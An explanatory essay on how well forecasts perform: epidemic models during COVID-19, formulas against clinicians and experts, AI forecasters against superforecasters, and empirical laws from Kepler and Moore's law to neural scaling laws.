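One team's record cannot settle which method is better. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where any team could submit weekly forecasts in a standard format. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. It also published a combined forecast, usually the median of those submitted.

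Teams submitted ranges as well as single numbers. The Hub's main measure, the weighted interval score, favors ranges that are narrow and contain the outcome, and lower scores are better. For a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, the score is the range's width plus ten times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If a team forecasts 100 to 200 deaths and 220 people die, it scores 100 + 10 × 20 = 300. A team that forecast 50 to 250 would score 200. The full measure combines several such ranges.

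In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. One of the models was a baseline that forecast deaths would stay at last week's level, and 18 models beat it. The table shows the combined forecast and seven of the others.

| Model | Method | Error relative to "no change" | Outcomes inside its 95% range |
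|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | All submissions | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Transmission equations | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | Transmission equations | 0.64 | 86% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 84% |
| IHME-SEIR | Transmission equations and fitted curves | 0.79 | 59% |
| LANL-GrowthRate | Statistical | 0.85 | 83% |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | Fitted curve | 1.13 | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Transmission equations | 1.37 | 31% |

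Models based on transmission equations produced two of the best forecasts and one of the worst. The UCLA team assumed that contacts would rise as states reopened, and its forecast ranges were far too narrow.

A later study, *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, compared 47 models in a similar European project and also found almost no systematic difference between mechanistic and statistical models after adjusting for how hard each forecast was. For influenza, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic ones up to 2020, but not consistently in recent seasons. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast better.

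One reason for the similarity is that most mechanistic forecasters also extrapolated from recent data. They estimated the current R and assumed that it, or its recent trend, would continue. Only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues scored assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

This also helps to explain why forecasts failed at turning points. Models usually forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. Exceptions were rare, but *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that two models that simulated individual people anticipated a fall in Polish cases in 2021. The teams behind both models had studied the effects of earlier restrictions in Poland, so they had some basis for estimating how much R would drop.

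Forecasts were also less accurate further ahead. Errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead, and three to four times larger at 20 weeks in the two models that forecast that far. But "no change" forecasts got worse too, and the models' advantage over them grew. Eleven models beat "no change" one week ahead, and 19 beat it four weeks ahead.

The combined forecast was only slightly better than the best single model. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that having many contributors has often done little to make combined forecasts of infectious diseases more accurate, and notes that the CDC's combined influenza forecast ranked fifth of 17 in 2022. But nobody knew in April 2020 which COVID-19 model would be best, and the combined forecast was the only one that beat the baseline in every state and territory.

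COVID-19 cases were much harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that only seven of 22 teams beat a forecast of no change at the state level. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the teams' 95% ranges. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. Chharia and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the case models did worse than a forecast of no change four weeks ahead, and that no type of model was best in every wave. People who die of COVID-19 usually test positive weeks earlier, so reported cases give an early indication of deaths, but forecasters had no equally good early indication of cases.

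### Vaccines and new variants

No country had begun mass vaccination against COVID-19 before December 2020, so statistical models had no past data on its effects to extrapolate from. A mechanistic model can represent vaccination by moving people out of the susceptible group. If R0 is 4 and 60% of people are immune, R is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and cases grow. If 80% are immune, R is 0.8 and cases shrink.

Such a model can also forecast a turning point when a new variant arrives. Suppose 1,000 people have an old variant whose R is 0.8, and ten have a new one that spreads 50% more easily, so its R is 1.2. With five days between infections, total new cases fall from 1,010 to about 160 over the first 60 days, then rise, passing 1,000 again after about 130 days. During the decline, a forecaster who had measured the new variant's share and its advantage could calculate when cases would start to rise, if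 nothing else changed R, whereas extending the trend in total cases would predict a continued fall.

In December 2020, researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to make projections of this kind for three to twelve months ahead. In a typical round, four to nine teams projected the same four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) compared the projections from 14 rounds with what happened.

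A projection can be wrong because its scenario did not happen or because the model was bad. To separate the two, Howerton and colleagues looked for the scenarios closest to reality and discarded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. Such a variant took over in half of the rounds, after 22 weeks on average. In the remaining weeks, the combined projection had 46% less error than a forecast of no change for cases, 39% less for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths.

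Beating a "no change" baseline several months ahead is an achievement, but that baseline is easy to beat over such a period. The Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts had smaller errors overall, although they had the advantage of more recent data. The scenario projections predicted only 24% of increases. Choosing the best-matching scenarios afterwards also favours the projections, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the scenarios they judged closest to reality did not give the best score, so some projections did well despite less realistic assumptions.

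The results varied greatly by variant. In 2021 the teams assumed roughly the right transmissibility for the Delta variant and warned that cases would rise again, but they missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection had faded faster than they expected, and people's behaviour had changed. For the first Omicron wave, the projections followed the weekly numbers closely for three months and were more accurate than the four-week forecasts of cases and admissions. The teams had early data from South Africa, and behaviour was fairly stable.

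Officials used the projections partly to compare policies, for example when they recommended updated boosters in 2022. Such a decision depends on the difference between the scenarios with and without boosters. Researchers cannot check that difference directly against events, because only one of the two scenarios can happen.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a Google system that uses AI to search for better forecasting models. A language model repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program, and the system scores each version on past data and chooses which to develop further. In a test on the 2024–25 season, its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's combined forecast.

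Google's programs had one unfair advantage in the test because hospitals often correct their figures, and the programs had the corrected figures while the CDC's forecasters had worked with the original ones. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised.

| Later correction to the latest figure | Google's error relative to the CDC's combined forecast |
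|---|---|
| At most 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Google's and the CDC's forecasts performed equally well where corrections had barely changed the figures. Bracher and Funk concluded that the corrected data explained virtually all of Google's advantage, though they still thought matching the CDC's forecast was impressive.

A live test avoids this problem because nobody has the corrected figures yet. In the 2025–26 season, a revised version of the system submitted real forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Martinson, Brenner and colleagues report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) that the system's combined forecast consistently matched or beat the CDC's. Bracher and Funk add that it ranked first for all three diseases.

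The programs in the earlier study often combined the two approaches, and some of the most successful joined a transmission model to a statistical model of recent trends. But the two components that appeared most often in successful combinations were a simple average of past seasons and a formula that extrapolates from recent weeks. The system scored programs only on forecasts up to three weeks ahead, so the ability to represent a new vaccine would have done little to improve a program's score.

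## Do people who know a case closely forecast better than a formula?

Epidemic models that included how the disease spreads were, on the whole, no better at forecasting deaths than models fitted to past figures. Psychologists had found a similar result decades earlier, when they compared professionals who knew a person's case in detail with formulas that used a few facts about it.

### Clinicians against formulas

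In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also forecast who would succeed on parole. They were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison between expert judgement and a formula.

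In 1941 Phyllis Wittman tested a 30-item scale for forecasting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was correct for roughly 81% of 343 patients, while the hospital's psychiatrists were correct for about 45%. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. So the psychiatrists had made useful observations, but the scale combined them into much better forecasts than the psychiatrists did.

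The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a forecast clinical if a person made it by judging the evidence, and statistical if a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table, produced it from the evidence. The statistical forecasts were at least as accurate as the clinical ones in every study. Meehl had at first counted one study in the clinicians' favor, but that result came from a statistical error.

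William Grove later led a much larger review, which he and four colleagues published in full in 2000. They found 136 studies in medicine, psychology, education, criminal justice and other fields. They counted a study as a win for either side only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in eight, and 64 were roughly ties. The clinicians won 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most studies they had all the formula's information and more. Their training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies they won had nothing obvious in common.

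Clinicians and formulas tied in almost half of the studies, so the review doesn't show that clinicians forecast badly. Grove and Meehl count a tie in favour of the formula because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital's case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

The comparisons also favor formulas in some ways. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's problems have only a few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that researchers judge the forecasts only by their average accuracy. He argues that, according to statistical theory, the formula should win under those conditions. But somebody first has to decide which outcomes to consider and which facts to record, and the studies did not test whether a formula could do that.

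### Formulas that barely use the data

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even a crude formula can forecast well. In one of his examples, graduate students in psychology forecast other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each student, such as test scores and ratings by classmates. The table shows the correlation between several kinds of forecast and the actual grades, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relation.

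| Forecast | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.33 |
| Formula imitating a judge | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to some students and tested on others | 0.57 |

To imitate a judge, researchers estimated how much weight she gave each fact, then applied those weights to every student. The imitation did better than the judge because it applied the weights more consistently than she did. The equal-weight formula put the ten facts on the same scale and added them up, regardless of which mattered most. It did slightly better than a formula whose weights a statistician had fitted to data.

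In Grove's review, formulas with fitted weights did best on average, and simple sums with equal weights did somewhat worse. Knowledge of a field is useful even for a simple sum, because someone has to know which facts matter and whether each one helps or harms. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe a formula that predicts the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters and accounts for 83% of the variation. The economist Orley Ashenfelter built it from the wine's age and the weather in the year the grapes grew. Winemakers already knew that warm summers and dry harvests make good wine.

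### Why the true model can lose

It may seem odd that a formula with obviously wrong weights could beat one fitted to the evidence. The statistician Galit Shmueli explained why in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Noise is the variation that would remain even with the correct model. Bias is how far off the forecasts are on average, for example because the model omits a real cause. Estimation variance is the error that comes from estimating the model's numbers from a limited sample, since a different sample would have given different numbers.

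Suppose tutoring raises pupils' test scores by 0.3 points on average, and scores without tutoring have a known average and a variance of 1. A forecaster has the scores of ten tutored pupils and wants to forecast the next pupil's score. If she ignores tutoring and forecasts the untutored average, she will be 0.3 too low on average, which adds 0.3² = 0.09 to her expected squared error. If she forecasts the average of the ten tutored scores instead, her forecast has no bias, but it has a variance of 1/10 = 0.10. Her total expected squared error is 1.09 if she ignores a real cause and 1.10 if she includes it.

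| Tutored pupils observed | Added error from ignoring tutoring | From estimating its effect | From using half the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.200 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

With 12 or more pupils, estimating the effect is better than ignoring it. The last column shows a compromise, in which the forecaster estimates the effect and then halves it. This is biased, but with ten pupils it beats both other methods. If she already knows that tutoring usually has small effects, she has good reason to halve the estimate. General knowledge of a subject can therefore improve a forecast even when it doesn't supply the exact number.

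A model with many small causes has to estimate the effect of each one, and each estimate adds error. A model that includes more of the real causes can therefore forecast worse than a simple one, especially when the data are few and noisy and the simple model omits only small effects. Equal weights have some bias but no estimation variance, because they are not estimated from the data. The omitted causes can still be real, so a researcher who wants to know whether tutoring works should keep it in the model, even if leaving it out gives better forecasts.

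### The broken leg

The clinicians' best argument came from Meehl himself. In his example, a sociologist's formula gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so he should obviously ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to be worth including in it, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they may affect quite a lot of cases. Someone who knows a person well should be able to spot them.

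A clinician who overrides a formula improves on it only if she is right more often than the formula when they disagree. Suppose a formula is right about 70 patients out of 100, and a clinician overrides it for 20 of them. If she is right about eight of those 20 and the formula about 12, she will be right about only 66 of the 100. Grove and Meehl reason that clinicians' overrides must usually be mistakes, since clinicians do not do better than formulas overall.

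Overriding a formula that is usually right takes strong evidence. Suppose a formula gives an 84% chance that Professor X will go to the cinema, which is odds of 5.25 to 1. A friend notices that he looks tired, and tiredness is three times as common among people who then stay at home as among people who go out. The odds fall to 1.75 to 1, so there is still a 64% chance that he will go. The friend's observation is relevant, but she should still forecast that he will go.

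Anyone can see a hip cast and knows what it prevents, but a parole board that thinks a prisoner has changed, or a dean who thinks an applicant is unusually determined, may be wrong about both the fact and how much it matters. People also tend to remember when they would have corrected the formula's mistake and forget when they would have introduced one. Sometimes they never learn of their mistakes. A dean, for example, does not find out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

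Grove and Meehl admit that their reasoning allows for some good overrides. Clinicians also disagree with formulas because they weigh the same facts inconsistently, and these mistakes could hide a smaller number of overrides based on genuine broken legs. Grove and Meehl advised overriding only on very clear evidence, but they knew of no study that had tested this advice. In 2018 the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li reported evidence from 15 companies that had begun testing applicants for service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner, as one would expect if the managers were seeing too many broken legs.

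### When intuition deserves trust

In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about experts, wrote a paper together. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions within seconds. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for the signs an expert notices to indicate what will happen, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

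Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions fairly well. Klein's colleagues found that experienced nurses could sometimes tell that a baby had an infection before blood tests showed it. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who seldom learn which diseases they missed. Parole boards get even poorer feedback, since they wait years for an outcome and see none for the prisoners they do not release.

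An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein also noted that formulas have the greatest advantage where the signs are weak but real, because statistical analysis of a large sample can detect them and a formula uses them the same way every time.

### Experts on politics, experiments and children's lives

Political experts rarely meet these conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He typically asked whether something, such as a country's economic growth, would stay about the same, rise or fall. The experts were about as accurate as someone who gave all three outcomes equal probability, and clearly less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends.

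Specialists forecast no better on their own subjects than well-read people from other fields, though both groups beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing. Some knowledge therefore helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. Tetlock also distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, from "foxes", who use many small ones. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to build a convincing story around their idea.

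The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock left out questions experts would find easy. This is fair, because an expert on France can rule out many things that someone who knows little about the country might not. But people consult experts mostly about questions whose answers are uncertain, and on those the specialists had no advantage.

Experts did better at forecasting an experiment whose outcome was much better understood. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid thousands of people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and offered different groups different incentives. They told 208 academic experts the results for three groups and asked them to forecast how hard the other 15 would work. In 2018 they reported that the experts' average forecast was close to the results and better than 96% of the individual forecasts.

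Experts forecast the amount of effort more accurately than students and online workers did, but were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. Neither well-cited professors nor specialists in the relevant field were more accurate than other experts. DellaVigna and Pope could use non-experts' accuracy on some incentives to pick out those who did as well as experts on the rest.

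In the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues asked how well anyone could forecast children's lives. They used a study that had followed about 4,200 American families from a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 facts about each family by the time the child was nine. Researchers had already published hundreds of papers using these data. The challenge's 160 teams forecast six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

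Salganik and his colleagues reported in 2020 that the best forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. These forecasts did only slightly better than a simple formula based on four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something similar. The teams could choose any method, so better statistics would probably not have helped much. In Shmueli's terms, most of the error seems to have been noise, at least for anyone limited to these data.

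### AI systems as forecasters

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Tetlock and Mellers called the most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters. This group stayed accurate in later years, though most of its members were not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

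AI systems have recently caught up with superforecasters on many short-range questions. These systems usually combine a language model with programs that search for news and average several forecasts. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead on ForecastBench, a test that compares them with language models. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of these, made by Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time.

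Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Its *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters seldom updated their forecasts and worked largely alone rather than in their usual teams, which are more accurate. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right about the age of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute lists their age as a weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

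The forecasting website Metaculus keeps its human baseline current by giving ten professional forecasters (Pros) the same questions as the AI bots in each tournament. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus then compares the combined forecast of the Pros with that of the ten best bots. In the table from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a score of 0 would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

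| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros' lead in both 2026 seasons was small enough to be due to chance. Some individual Pros still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, but that was down from nine in the spring. These results are better evidence than ForecastBench that AI systems have about matched top human forecasters. However, Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts mostly by taking the median, not through the team discussion that Good Judgment recommends.

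Good Judgment also suspects that some systems do little more than copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices indicate probabilities. On ForecastBench, one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably beaten those prices as of August. Repeating the price was therefore a very good baseline on these questions.

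Forecasters still need some specialist knowledge. Language models learn from large amounts of specialist writing and can look up more, but they lack personal experience of a subject. De Neufville (2026) had expected this to hold them back, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* he now thinks that human forecasters often rely on judgment only because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can check how often similar events have happened for almost every part of a question. To answer one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with the company that makes it, but his explanation fits Meehl's results, since the systems also do well by gathering many relevant facts and starting from the usual rate.

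These tests mostly use questions that can be settled within weeks or months, and they are weaker evidence about forecasts that depend on knowing what causes what. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander also reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. The institute's researchers expect AI systems' conditional forecasts to improve gradually, but think they are still worse than those of the best superforecasters.

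Conditional questions can also mislead people who want to know about causes. If a recession makes voters throw out the government, a bad economy will tend to follow a change of government even if the new one did no harm. To test whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and replay it from there many times, which nobody can do with an election.

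## Can a law be trusted to forecast when nobody knows why it holds?

A phenomenological law is a regularity fitted to observations without being derived from underlying causes. Ernest Burgess could forecast which prisoners would break parole from 21 facts about each one without knowing why those facts mattered, and seismologists use the Gutenberg–Richter law although they disagree about its cause. Many forecasts about AI rest on phenomenological laws that are only a few years old, but astronomers and chip makers have relied on such laws for much longer.

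### Kepler's laws and Newton's

Between 1609 and 1619, Johannes Kepler published three laws that he had fitted to Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and they speed up as they approach it. The third law is T² = a³, where T is a planet's year in Earth years and a is its average distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(1.524³) ≈ 1.88 Earth years, and it does.

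Kepler wrongly thought the rotating Sun swept the planets around with a force like magnetism, but his forecasts didn't depend on that explanation. He calculated that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. Pierre Gassendi watched the crossing from Paris and found Mercury about a quarter of a degree from its place in Kepler's tables. Tables based on Copernicus's work were about five degrees out.

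Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real. It must be possible to describe the pattern more briefly than by listing the data, and the description must support predictions clearly better than chance. Kepler's laws pass easily, but passing the test doesn't show how far a pattern extends.

In 1687 Isaac Newton derived Kepler's laws from gravity and showed that they are only approximately true. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass and pulls on the Sun, so it completes its 12-year orbit about two days sooner than the third law implies. The planets also pull on one another. By the eighteenth century Jupiter was running ahead of its expected position and Saturn was falling behind. Edmond Halley's tables extended both drifts into the future. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that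 the two planets' pull on each other causes the drifts and reverses them in a cycle of about 900 years, so Halley's extrapolation would have worked for a while and then become steadily worse.

Newton's theory also covered cases for which Kepler had no law. Kepler believed that comets travel in straight lines. Halley used Newton's theory to argue that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single comet that would return in about 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated that Jupiter and Saturn had delayed it by 618 days, and that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. Its closest approach came on 13 March.

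### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier's correct prediction of Neptune and his mistaken prediction of Vulcan also show how far a forecaster can trust a well-tested theory. He calculated Neptune's position from the errors in tables of Uranus's motion that Alexis Bouvard had published in 1821, and he was right to within a degree.

To begin the calculation, Le Verrier had to guess Neptune's distance from the Sun. He used the Titius–Bode law, a formula that nobody could explain. It gives the planets' distances in astronomical units as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Johann Titius and Johann Bode had published it by 1772, before anyone had discovered the last three bodies in the table.

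| Body | Discovered | Distance from the formula | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | Antiquity | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The formula passed two real tests and failed the third. Nobody knew of a mechanism behind it, so nobody had a reason to expect either result. Le Verrier's final estimate of Neptune's distance was also much too large, but he got the direction right. Uranus had passed Neptune in about 1822, and the errors in Uranus's predicted position showed the direction of the pull much better than the distance to its source.

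The case for Vulcan rested on a much smaller error. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and in 1859 Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the known planets left 38 arcseconds per century of this turning unexplained (about a hundredth of a degree). Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to him that he had seen a small object cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him and in January 1860 wrongly announced that Lescarbault had found Vulcan. Einstein's theory later gave the missing amount, by then measured at 43 arcseconds, with no adjustable numbers.

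Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, from a theory with an excellent record. But Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun, where the Sun's gravity is strongest and Newton's law is least accurate. Newton himself didn't know why masses attract each other. His theory was deeper than Kepler's and held much more widely, but it was also a law that fitted the cases people had checked.

### Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

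In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and forecast that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that every two years for 50 years gives 2,300 × 2²⁵, or about 77 billion. Apple's M1 Max chip of 2021 had 57 billion.

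Forecasts that people reasoned from physics did worse than Moore's law. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that transistors could not get much shorter than a quarter of a micrometre. Manufacturers passed that size in the late 1990s and kept making transistors smaller, because engineers found materials and designs that the calculation had not included. Moore's law was also partly self-fulfilling, because it was so well known that companies planned their products and factories around it.

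Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, seemed to follow an equally good trend. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 66 megahertz in early 1993 to 3.06 gigahertz in late 2002, doubling about every 21 months. At that rate they would have reached about 160 gigahertz by late 2012. The speeds up to 2002 showed no sign that this growth was about to slow, but Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip in 2004, and its desktop chips in 2012 still ran at less than 4 gigahertz.

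The reason was heat. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage, and how often it switches. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens as transistors shrink. If every length shrinks by a factor of 1.4, capacitance and voltage can fall by the same factor and switching speed can rise by it, so each transistor uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gets no hotter. But if the voltage doesn't fall, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles.

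Engineers had to stop lowering the voltage because transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Lowering the voltage at which they switch on by a tenth of a volt increases the leak at least tenfold. Dennard and his colleagues had already noticed that shrinking a transistor does not improve this behaviour. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that, if nothing changed, chips would soon give off as much heat per area as a nuclear reactor.

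So physics revealed a problem that the trend did not. It also distinguished two trends that looked equally steady on a chart. Heat limited how fast transistors could switch but not how many would fit on a chip, so Moore's law continued. But knowing the physics did not guarantee a good forecast. While Gelsinger was giving his warning, Intel expected its new processor design to reach 10 gigahertz.

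### Neural scaling laws

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula linking a neural network's error to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Language models learn by guessing the next word of a text, and their error is larger the less probability they gave to the word that came next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula as

L = L0 + aC^(−b),

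where L is the error, C is the computing power, and a and b are fitted numbers. L0 is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible error. Taking logarithms gives log(L − L0) = log a − b log C, so the reducible error falls along a straight line if both axes of the graph are logarithmic.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that the exponent b was about 0.05 for language models. Since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, using ten times the computing power cuts the reducible error by about 11%. Halving that error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power.

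This law has been used to make at least one impressive forecast. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

But different formulas can fit the same results. Kaplan's formula had no floor (L0), which can't be right in the long run, because no model could predict every next word of a text perfectly. The table compares two invented formulas, one with a floor of 0 and one with a floor of 1.

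| Computing power | Error from 3C^(−0.05) | Error from 1 + 2C^(−0.083) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| 1 million | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| 1 billion | 1.06 | 1.36 |

The formulas are hard to tell apart from the first four rows alone, but at a billion the second formula gives an error 28% higher.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that included a minimum error no model could go below. It implied a b of about 0.15 when developers increase a model's size and its data together, which means that halving the reducible error takes roughly a hundred times the computing power. Kaplan's results had suggested spending most extra computing power on larger models. Hoffmann's team instead trained a model called Chinchilla on more data, and it beat a model four times its size that had used about as much computing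 power. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to details such as how Kaplan's team had adjusted the early stages of training. Kaplan's formula had fitted his data well but led developers to build models that were too large for the computing power they used.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) introduces a formula that handles several quantities changing at once, and reports that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier ones. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that neural scaling laws lack the centuries of precise evidence behind physical laws, and that their shape may come partly from fitting formulas that are too rigid.

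Scaling laws also give only conditional forecasts, since they don't predict how much computing power and data developers will use. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, if their use of data kept growing.

Developers have meanwhile found other ways to use computing power. They now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. They also let models compute for longer before answering. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model showed that each tenfold increase in computing power, whether for this training or for answering, raised accuracy on competition mathematics by a similar number of points. That trend cannot continue beyond 100%. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues found that performance during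 reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and they could predict the result of a large training run from smaller ones. The formulas of 2020 and 2022 were fitted to a different kind of training, so they could not have predicted these curves.

### Why might the scaling laws hold?

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes the mainstream explanation, which is that the data have a power-law structure and networks learn the most common things first. Suppose a network has to learn separate facts, and the k-th most common fact accounts for 1/(k(k + 1)) of the questions, so the first accounts for half of them, the second for a sixth and the third for a twelfth. Once the network has learned the first n facts, it still gets 1/(n + 1) of the questions wrong, which is a tenth after 9 facts and a hundredth after 99. If the number of facts it learns is proportional to the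 computing power, the error follows a power law with b close to 1. When rare facts make up more of the questions, b is smaller.

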